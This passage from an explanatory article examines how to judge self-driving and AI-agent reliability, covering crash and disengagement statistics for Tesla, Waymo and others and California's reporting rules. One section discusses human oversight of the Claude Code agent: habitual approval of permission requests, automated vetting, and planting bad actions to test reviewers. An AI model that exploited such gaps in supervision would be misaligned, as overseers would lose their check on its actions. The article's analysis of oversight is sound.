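The run is still some evidence of safety. Cars with twice the human crash rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. Cars with a quarter of the human rate would have had a 68% chance, about three times the chance for cars that match the human rate.

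This comparison assumes that a "notable" incident means a police-reportable crash, but Tesla did not define the word in its claim. A narrower definition would make the record less impressive, because fewer incidents would count against it. If "notable" meant that someone was hurt, the better benchmark would be Kalra and Paddock's 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers have about a three in four chance of covering 380,000 miles without a reported injury.

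Tesla also has to report crashes of its automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, counts three driverless crashes a month in these reports from May to July, so between six and nine had happened by the day of the claim. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, noted in July that Tesla had filed four more crash reports, one for a collision involving a remote operator. If every reported crash counts as a failure, the 380,000 miles were not a failure-free run, and the 7.9 bound does not apply.

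Tesla's statement could still be true, because federal reports include some minor events. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists one from September, in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. Few human drivers would report a pothole to the police, so it would also be wrong to compare the federal count directly with the human figure of 4.06.

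The surge in driverless crashes that Motorhead describes after July, with nine in August and six in September, came as mileage also surged. Total mileage passed one million by 3 September (James 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*; Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and was nearly two million by the end of that month, according to Motorhead. The fifteen crashes in August and September happened over roughly 1.5 million miles, which is a lower rate than six to nine in the first 380,000 or so. The counts are too small to prove that the cars improved, but they don't support the idea that the driverless crash rate rose.

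Some failures don't appear in a crash count. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, opened for review on 9 October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the file lists no crashes. If the allegation is right, a car could speed through a school zone every school day without crashing, as long as no child stepped into the road.

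### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

The aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours is far stricter than the human driving record, but it is not excessive. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. The target formally excludes software faults, and the aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for them because its writers did not trust the available methods for estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the target comes from an analysis of risk, it has to cover failures from every cause, including software design faults.

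In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before its first failure. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see that failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten. Either wait would produce only about one failure, too few for a precise estimate.

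Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. Chatbot makers can run a great many conversations at once, but as Butler and Finelli point out, testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Checking a billion medical answers would require either an impossible amount of work from doctors or another AI system, which makes mistakes of its own.

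Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They begin with an observer's belief about the failure rate before the test and calculate what it should be afterwards. Suppose the observer knows nothing and treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After a clean period of length t₀, the probability of a further clean period of length t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half. An observer who accepted the July claim and knew nothing else about Tesla's cars should have expected an even chance of another 380,000 miles without a notable incident, and about a 0.4% chance of 100 million. The same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, so the common misreading of the confidence bound happens to be correct for this observer.

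Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody really starts from such complete ignorance, so they also consider an engineer who has reasons to trust the software. In one of their examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test without failing. An engineer who gives it that 50% chance after the test must have given it 46% before, so six weeks of failure-free operation added only four percentage points.

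A good track record gives only limited support for that initial confidence. If a company's last n products all met the requirement, and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave about an 8% chance that the next product falls short. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that someone has verified that all ten succeeded. Zhao and colleagues offer a more cautious way to use such evidence, conservative Bayesian inference, which draws the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with what the assessor already believes.

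Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Testers tend to meet the common faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

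Software can still be extremely reliable. Until a large outage in January 1990, the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But people learned this from years of use across many copies, not from a test before installation. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for instance, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

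### What breaks the arithmetic

Every bound above assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Zhao and colleagues consider this an acceptable approximation for self-driving cars in many practical situations, but when either assumption is wrong, a run without failures can look like much stronger evidence than it is.

*Correlated trials* provide less evidence than independent ones. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 300 questions, ten on each of 30 topics, and the chatbot gets either all ten or none right on each topic. The 300 questions then amount to only 30 trials, so if the chatbot makes no errors, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Repeated miles on the same streets also add less evidence, because a car that can handle a junction on Monday will probably handle it on Tuesday.

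A tester who counts from the first trial and has seen no failures can stop whenever the record looks good, and the bound still holds, because a system worse than the bound rarely lasts that long without failing. The bound no longer holds if the tester restarts the count after a failure. For example, a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of answering its first 300 questions correctly. But a maker who starts again after each mistake will get a clean run of 300 after about 1,940 questions on average, and can then advertise it.

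Several companies can produce the same effect without any of them restarting. If five companies each drove 380,000 miles with cars that crashed at the human rate, there would be a 70% chance that at least one had a clean record to announce. A company can also choose its record by deciding what counts as a failure after seeing the incidents. Publishing the definition in advance would prevent this.

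Developers usually update self-driving cars while they collect test miles, which raises the question of which miles still count. If a company spread 380,000 clean miles evenly over ten versions, the newest would have only 38,000, and the upper bound on its incident rate would be 79 per million miles instead of 7.9. Discarding all the earlier miles is often too strict, since many updates change little. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a separate safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, might keep the overall failure rate roughly constant as the driving software changes. That argument depends on the particular design, and the maker would have to support it. A maker who repairs a fault also cannot delete the failure and count the earlier miles as a clean run, because a bad repair can make the system worse by any amount.

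A long record can contain almost no evidence about the cases that matter if it was collected under unrepresentative conditions. If a chatbot has answered 3,000 questions correctly but only ten were about medicine, the upper bound on its error rate for medical questions is still 26%. Tesla's July record has this limitation too. The company has since expanded well beyond Austin and introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight Cybercab crashes in its first two months of service. Those crashes do not give a crash rate without the Cybercab's mileage, and the earlier record cannot supply one because those miles were driven in other cars.

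By December, Tesla was announcing 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not determine whether the total included miles driven with a safety monitor on board. This matters a lot because a monitor who takes over in time can prevent a crash that the car would have had on its own.

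## What do intervention rates measure?

An *intervention* is a human taking over from, correcting or stopping a system while it works. Companies testing self-driving cars can count a safety monitor's interventions as well as crashes. They usually publish the inverse of the intervention rate, miles driven per intervention, so a higher figure looks better. For an AI agent, the equivalent is tasks or steps per human correction.

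Engineers like intervention rates because interventions are far more common than crashes. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 100 events. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 51 million miles for a car that crashes as often as human drivers do. If a test driver takes over every 1,000 miles, estimating the intervention rate takes only 100,000 miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover in less than two days. A small company can therefore know its intervention rate quite precisely long before it has a useful estimate of its crash rate, though the intervention rate may not be a good guide to the crash rate.

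### California's disengagement reports

The best-known intervention figures come from California. Under the state's testing rules for self-driving cars, as Autoblog (2014) described them that May, companies had to send the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report of every disengagement.

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the autonomous mode switching off because of a detected failure in the technology, or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. Companies also had to report the miles each car drove each month, the type of road, a plain-language account of the cause, and whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement.

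Journalists and investors had little information besides California's disengagement reports, which Claims Journal (2020) called the only standardised measure of autonomous vehicle technology available to the American public. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in the reports discussed in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the 2020 figure as 29,945.

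The DMV published the last reports on 20 February 2026. They covered more than 9 million test miles, driven between December 2024 and November 2025. In announcing them, in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the department cautioned that they were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The campaign group Consumer Watchdog made exactly that comparison in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (Consumer Watchdog), using these figures:

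| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog misread an average when its headline said that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". If disengagements occurred at random, at a constant average rate of one per 646 miles, about a third of all 700-mile stretches would have none.

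The differences between the companies are too large to be explained by luck. Zoox had only twenty disengagements, but even after a generous allowance for chance, its figure would be about 39,000 miles per disengagement, twice Waymo's. This doesn't show that Zoox's cars drove better, because the figure depends on much besides the driving.

### Why the same car can have different rates

Intervention rates depend partly on how cautious the test drivers are. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If its drivers take over only for that mistake, the company reports 10,000 miles per disengagement. If another company tests the same car and its drivers take over nine more times over the same distance because they feel unsure, it reports 1,000. The second company looks ten times worse even though it is testing more carefully. California's definition allowed such differences because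 drivers and companies had to judge for themselves when safety "requires" a takeover.

Routes matter at least as much. Suppose car A needs a takeover every 1,000 miles on city streets and every 20,000 miles on freeways, while car B needs takeovers twice as often on both. Car A does 90% of its testing in the city and averages about 1,100 miles per takeover. Car B does 90% of its testing on freeways and averages about 3,400, so the worse car looks about three times as reliable. This problem arose in California. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) noted that Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, with its hills and cable cars, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs or on freeways.

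Companies also disagreed about which takeovers to report, which is why Robohub called disengagements "a messy statistic." According to Consumerist's *Apple, Uber, Tesla Ask California To Revise Rules For Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Apple wanted to leave out takeovers to get through construction zones, takeovers at the driver's discretion, and system errors that did not affect safety. A company might have 20 takeovers in 10,000 miles: eight for construction, seven at the driver's discretion, and five for failures that affected safety. It would report 500 miles per takeover if it counted all of them, and 2,000 if it followed Apple's suggestion.

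The most serious problem is that nobody observes what the car would have done without the takeover. Waymo's drivers or systems disengaged the automation 174 times in 3.35 million miles. If 1% of those events would otherwise have ended in a crash, the takeovers prevented about 0.5 crashes per million miles; if 10%, about 5. Kalra and Paddock put reported crashes by human drivers at 1.9 per million miles, so the same 174 disengagements could come from a car much safer than a human driver or one much more dangerous.

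Engineers can replay the recorded scene in a simulator to see what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. The result depends on what they assume about other road users, such as whether the cyclist would have braked. Disengagement counts also miss cases where the driver should have taken over but did not. Unless the car hits something, these cases may not appear in the figures at all.

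Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems, provided its routes and instructions stay the same. Nuro averaged 2,022 miles per disengagement in 2019, according to The Verge Today, and 2,044 in 2024, before falling to 646 in 2025. At the 2024 rate, it would have had about 77 disengagements in 2025 instead of 244. Something had changed, possibly the software, the roads or the drivers' instructions. The count alone doesn't show which, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask, and the regulator could start with the causes written in the reports.

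Waymo's figure was also worse in 2025 than in 2020. But companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service, and the remaining test miles may have involved newer vehicles and less familiar places, so the change does not show five years of decline.

### What California counts now

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 kept disengagement reports. After hearing from the industry, the department dropped them in a December revision, and the new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies instead report three kinds of event, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as follows.

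| Event | What counts | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| System failure relevant to driving | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably | Test vehicles with a driver |
| Immobilisation | The vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely | Driverless vehicles |
| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking harder than 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or higher | Test vehicles with or without a driver |

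Companies must also report their mileage, monthly for testing and quarterly for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*.

The industry had a reasonable case for the change. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the DMV that broad definitions would lead to inconsistent reports and public misunderstanding, and wanted objective measures alongside figures for human drivers. *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2024), from a carmakers' group, had already questioned whether disengagements were a valid measure of safety and argued that collecting more data could make real safety problems harder to spot. The new definition also removes a bad incentive, because a test driver who takes over simply to be careful no longer makes the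 company's figures worse.

But the new definition may worsen the disagreement over what to report. If a car with no broken parts misjudges a gap in traffic and the test driver brakes, one company could call that a malfunction and another could disagree. San Francisco's transport agency, in *Revised Proposed Amendments to the California Code of Regulations* (SFMTA, 2025), did not necessarily oppose replacing disengagements, but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than the old one. The final rules do close one loophole by requiring companies to report a system failure whatever their simulations predict would have happened next.

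The agency also objected to the braking threshold. Apart from freeways, San Francisco has virtually no roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so the rule will probably produce no braking reports from the city where California's self-driving cars have driven most. A car can kill a pedestrian at lower speeds. The agency acknowledged that hard braking is ambiguous even when companies report it. A car may brake hard because a child ran into the road, or because it failed to slow down earlier.

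The public also loses a data series. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) asked for disengagement rates to stay, with mileage broken down by area, type of road and time of day, and for all the data to be public. That breakdown would have dealt with much of the problem of easy routes. Under the final rules, companies mark what they consider confidential and supply a redacted version, which the state may have to release under its public records law.

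The industry was right that disengagement rates could not be used to rank companies, but that is a better reason to publish them with more context than to stop publishing them. The DMV could have kept collecting the old count alongside the new ones for a year or two, so that researchers could see how they relate. Without that overlap, a low number of system failures in 2027 could mean that the cars have improved since 2025 or just that the definition is narrower.

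However, the new rules partly fill a large gap in the old series. Companies no longer had to report disengagements once they moved from testing to commercial deployment, which is when they began carrying most of their passengers. They must now report mileage and immobilisations during deployment too.

### Tesla owners keep their own count

California's disengagement reports did not cover systems that need constant human supervision, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software. Elon Musk has refused to share Tesla's internal disengagement data, according to Fortune (2025), so some Tesla owners log their own. The FSD Community Tracker classes a disengagement as critical if, for example, the driver took over to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light, and as non-critical if, for example, the driver was correcting a wrong lane.

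In July 2025, the tracker showed about one critical disengagement every 340 miles. At that rate, someone who took a single four-mile ride would have had about a 99% chance of seeing none, but an owner who drove 10,000 miles in a year would have had to step in for safety about 29 times.

The tracker has the same weaknesses as California's reports and some of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that when the tracker's organiser counted only city driving in January 2025, the figure was just 40 miles. The participants are volunteers, and each decides what counts as critical. Tesla also tends to release new versions first to a small group of users, who may drive differently from those who get the software later.

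Such changes make sudden jumps hard to interpret. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* describes a roughly twentyfold rise in miles per critical disengagement with version 14.1, then a fall almost to the level of version 13 with 14.2. *Tesla's FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating, says analyst* reports Gordon Johnson's figures for city driving alone, which fell from 4,109 miles to 809. The software may have got worse, but at one critical disengagement every 4,109 miles, owners would need to log about 400,000 miles on one version to estimate its rate to within 20%, even if the drivers and roads stayed the same.

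Tesla has since given drivers a reason to intervene less. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter* describes an on-screen display of the miles driven since the last intervention. A driver with 900 miles on the counter may wait a moment longer to see whether the car corrects itself. If so, the display would improve the intervention rate while making the driving more dangerous.

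### Help that the passenger does not see

A robotaxi with nobody in the front seat may still have human help. California's rules distinguish a *remote driver*, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, from a *remote assistant*, who gives it information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot handle. A passenger may not be able to tell whether a stopped car is waiting for advice or for traffic.

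If remote assistants help on 50 of every 1,000 trips, the cars complete only 95% of trips alone. Passengers may not notice the help, so all 1,000 may report that the car drove itself. Someone who takes ten trips has a 40% chance of taking at least one that needed help.

A robotaxi's good record belongs to both the car and its remote support staff. A passenger who only wants to get home might reasonably not care which of them handled a problem, since the company sells them together. But the record may not last if the fleet grows faster than the staff, a network fault cuts the connection, or many cars need help at once. The assistants can also make mistakes, as one did when a robotaxi encountered a school bus.

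The new Californian counts leave out most of this help, because a car that stops, gets advice and drives on by itself does not meet the definition of an immobilisation. San Francisco's transport agency warned that a car could wait 10, 20 or even 30 minutes for a remote worker without its operator counting it as unable to continue. The state requires companies to describe when their cars call for assistance and how quickly staff respond, but those descriptions don't show how often cars call. The number of calls per 1,000 miles would show how much of the driving still depends on people.

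### Do fewer interruptions mean a better agent?

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

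The first figure alone would prove little. If an agent makes ten mistakes and its user checks everything, she may intervene ten times. If she checks only half of its work, she may intervene five times, and the agent will seem to have improved. The higher success rate makes a real improvement more likely, though people may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

Among the wider public, the intervention rate depends on the user's experience. People with little experience of Claude Code let it work without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while those with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Counting interruptions as failures would make Claude Code appear to fail almost twice as often for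 experienced users.

A likelier explanation is that the two groups supervise differently. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they can refuse one without interrupting anything. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic points out that part of the shift may also reflect preference, because the product asks for approval by default and people change the settings once they know how.

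Users who approve every step aren't necessarily paying attention either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and the company suspects that many do so out of habit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". But 97% would also be the right approval rate if 97% of the requests were harmless.

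To tell these apart, researchers could plant known bad actions in a safe test environment and measure what share of them users refuse. If users refused only bad actions and caught all of them, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 3% of the agent's requests were bad. If they caught only one in five, the same rate would mean that 15% were bad.

Anthropic has moved many users to an "auto mode", in which software rather than the user vets the agent's actions. The company says auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. It may well be safer than a tired person clicking "approve", but it also changes what the intervention rate measures, because users who see fewer requests will refuse fewer, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

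## What can a very long record show, and what does it miss?

Unlike most fleets, Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough for people to judge them by their crashes instead of their interventions. Waymo reports that they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company publishes its mileage and crash figures for Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

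The company estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Its published percentages imply roughly these numbers of crashes:

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
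| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The ranges allow only for chance variation in Waymo's own crashes. The range for serious crashes is the widest because it depends on three crashes. The figure was 92% in an earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles, and 94% in the June update (Waymo, 2026), at 220 million. The June figures also imply three serious crashes, so the rise to 95% came from driving about 50 million more miles without a fourth. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time.

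Waymo did these analyses itself. Some have passed peer review, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers the first 56.7 million miles. The later updates apply the same methods to new data, which anyone can download to redo the arithmetic. The crash data comes from federally required reports, but the mileage comes from Waymo.

### How to build a human benchmark

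To calculate how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then divides each area into small cells and gives more weight to the cells where its cars drive most, since busy districts tend to have more crashes per mile. According to *Dynamic Benchmarks*, this weighting raises the human crash rate for San Francisco by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity.

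A higher human crash rate makes Waymo look better, but the adjustment can also lower that rate. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a fleet that first tested in parts of San Francisco with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved into areas where the expected human rate was over 30% above that average. The county average would therefore have been too easy a benchmark during testing and too hard a one after the launch. Such corrections can also weaken a company's claim. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, one manufacturer's more automated cars appeared to crash 43% less often than its less automated ones, but the advantage shrank to 10% after researchers adjusted for freeway driving.

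Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to police. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so it divides the reported human rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and reporting habits may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

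An easier mistake is to confuse the number of crashes with the number of crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so it needs the second figure for comparison. Using the first would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are. Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.9 also counts crashes, which is one reason it is so much lower than the 4.06 in the comparison with Tesla.

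### An independent count

The 4.06 figure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024, and had to account for the two groups reporting different crashes. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while human drivers in California and Texas don't have to report damage below $1,000.

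The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Many described the same event, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, were not crashes or did not involve the automated system, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. An airbag deployment counted as a yes, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

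They counted the 159 crashes for which they answered "yes" or "maybe". Waymo had 89 of these, including 64 in which the car had no human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
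| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.555 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's crash rate depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged too minor to count. Before those exclusions, its driverless cars had 372 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Waymo's true rate would match the human one only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 reportable crashes out of 308, which seems unlikely. Across all companies, the federal records mention police involvement in only 16% of the crashes the researchers judged too minor. If they had wrongly excluded that share of Waymo's, its true rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

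However, Teoh and colleagues worked from descriptions that the companies wrote. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of federal reports. The model classed 18% of crashes with a recorded airbag deployment as not reportable because the written descriptions never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by counting every recorded deployment, but they could not correct for every missing detail.

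The choice of human drivers for comparison makes the biggest difference in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in the city. Their human rate for injury crashes there is 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Allowing for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5 in this roughly fivefold gap, so most of it must come from other choices, such as which streets and years to include. Waymo's reported 90% reduction in San Francisco injury crashes therefore depends heavily on its benchmark. But even against 1.27, with no allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 47% lower.

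### Two crashes in Austin

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of the study, lists Austin as the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, with a crash rate 4% higher. The study's appendix shows that Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would average 1.93. Two was the closest possible count to that average, since one crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate and three would have put it 55% above.

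The rule of three does not apply once failures have occurred, but a similar calculation gives the range of crash rates that two crashes leave open. Let m be the average number of crashes a fleet would have in 555,000 miles. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, then

chance of two or fewer = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

The first chance falls to 2.5% when m is 7.22, and the second when m is 0.24. Dividing both values of m by 0.555 gives a 95% interval from 0.44 to 13.0 crashes per million miles. The true crash rate of Waymo's cars in Austin could therefore be anywhere from 87% lower than that of human drivers to 3.7 times as high.

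A fleet with Waymo's four-city average of 1.28 crashes per million miles would have a 16% chance of two or more crashes over the distance driven in Austin. A fleet that crashed twice as often as human drivers would have a 26% chance of two or fewer. The study's two Austin crashes are therefore too few to show either that Waymo had a problem there or that it was about as safe as human drivers.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the earlier comparison. Its figures imply about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68, or 84% fewer. Even allowing for chance, the reduction is at least about 70%. The two comparisons are not strictly continuous, because IIHS counted a different outcome and Waymo built the benchmark used here. But a benchmark less favourable to Waymo would be very unlikely to eliminate such a large difference.

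Small samples can also make a company look better than it is. In June, Waymo reported that its cars had had no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Drivers with the human crash rate would have a 30% chance of the same clean record. The Atlanta mileage was enough to show large reductions in injuries and airbag deployments, which are more common, but it provided little evidence about serious crashes.

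### What the mileage says about deaths

Fatal crashes are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 cases of a human driver being in a fatal crash over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in its 50 million driverless miles through 2024. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 over that distance, with a one in three chance of none, so Waymo's record is only weak evidence that its fatal crash rate is lower than theirs.

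Over 271.3 million miles, the same human rate gives an average of six. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too short for a statistically significant result. Its count of serious crashes includes them, so at most the three in that count were fatal. How much this proves depends on the exact number:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
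|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

By the usual 5% standard, zero or one fatal crash would be good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but two or three would not. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a single speeding driver who hits a stationary robotaxi could change the conclusion.

The human average of six is uncertain because fatal crash rates vary with place and time. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a 7.5-fold difference between Memphis and Boston, and a rate 6.2 times higher on weekend nights than in weekday daytime. If the right average for Waymo's streets and hours were three, even a record with no fatal crashes would barely meet the 5% standard.

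### Is the average driver the right comparison?

Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, tired, distracted or aggressive drivers. Critics object that beating this average is a low bar for a machine that can't get drunk or tired, and Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

Waymo replies that the average is useful for estimating how the number of crashes changes when its cars replace ordinary driving. It also points out that a crash rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or sober. Both replies are fair, but they mainly help a city official. A sober, experienced driver deciding whether to drive home or hail a robotaxi needs to know how the robotaxi compares with drivers like her.

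The available evidence gives her a partial answer. To match Waymo's result in the IIHS study, she would need a crash rate 68% below average. For serious crashes, her rate would need to be at least 85% below average, even at the cautious end of the range in Waymo's data. Some careful drivers may match the first figure, particularly in light traffic. But good driving cannot prevent every crash, because other people cause many of them. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes.

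Researchers have tried stricter comparisons. Scanlon and colleagues describe earlier work by Goodall, who used studies of everyday driving to estimate crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which California's DMV sponsored, used Uber drivers in San Francisco as its benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison based on insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, it had 86% and 90% fewer. This suggests that older cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, although the group driving newer cars still includes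 drunk drivers.

Another objection is that driverless cars can be empty, while a human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board. Jang found that 66% of comparable human crashes caused an injury, compared with 28% of driverless crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

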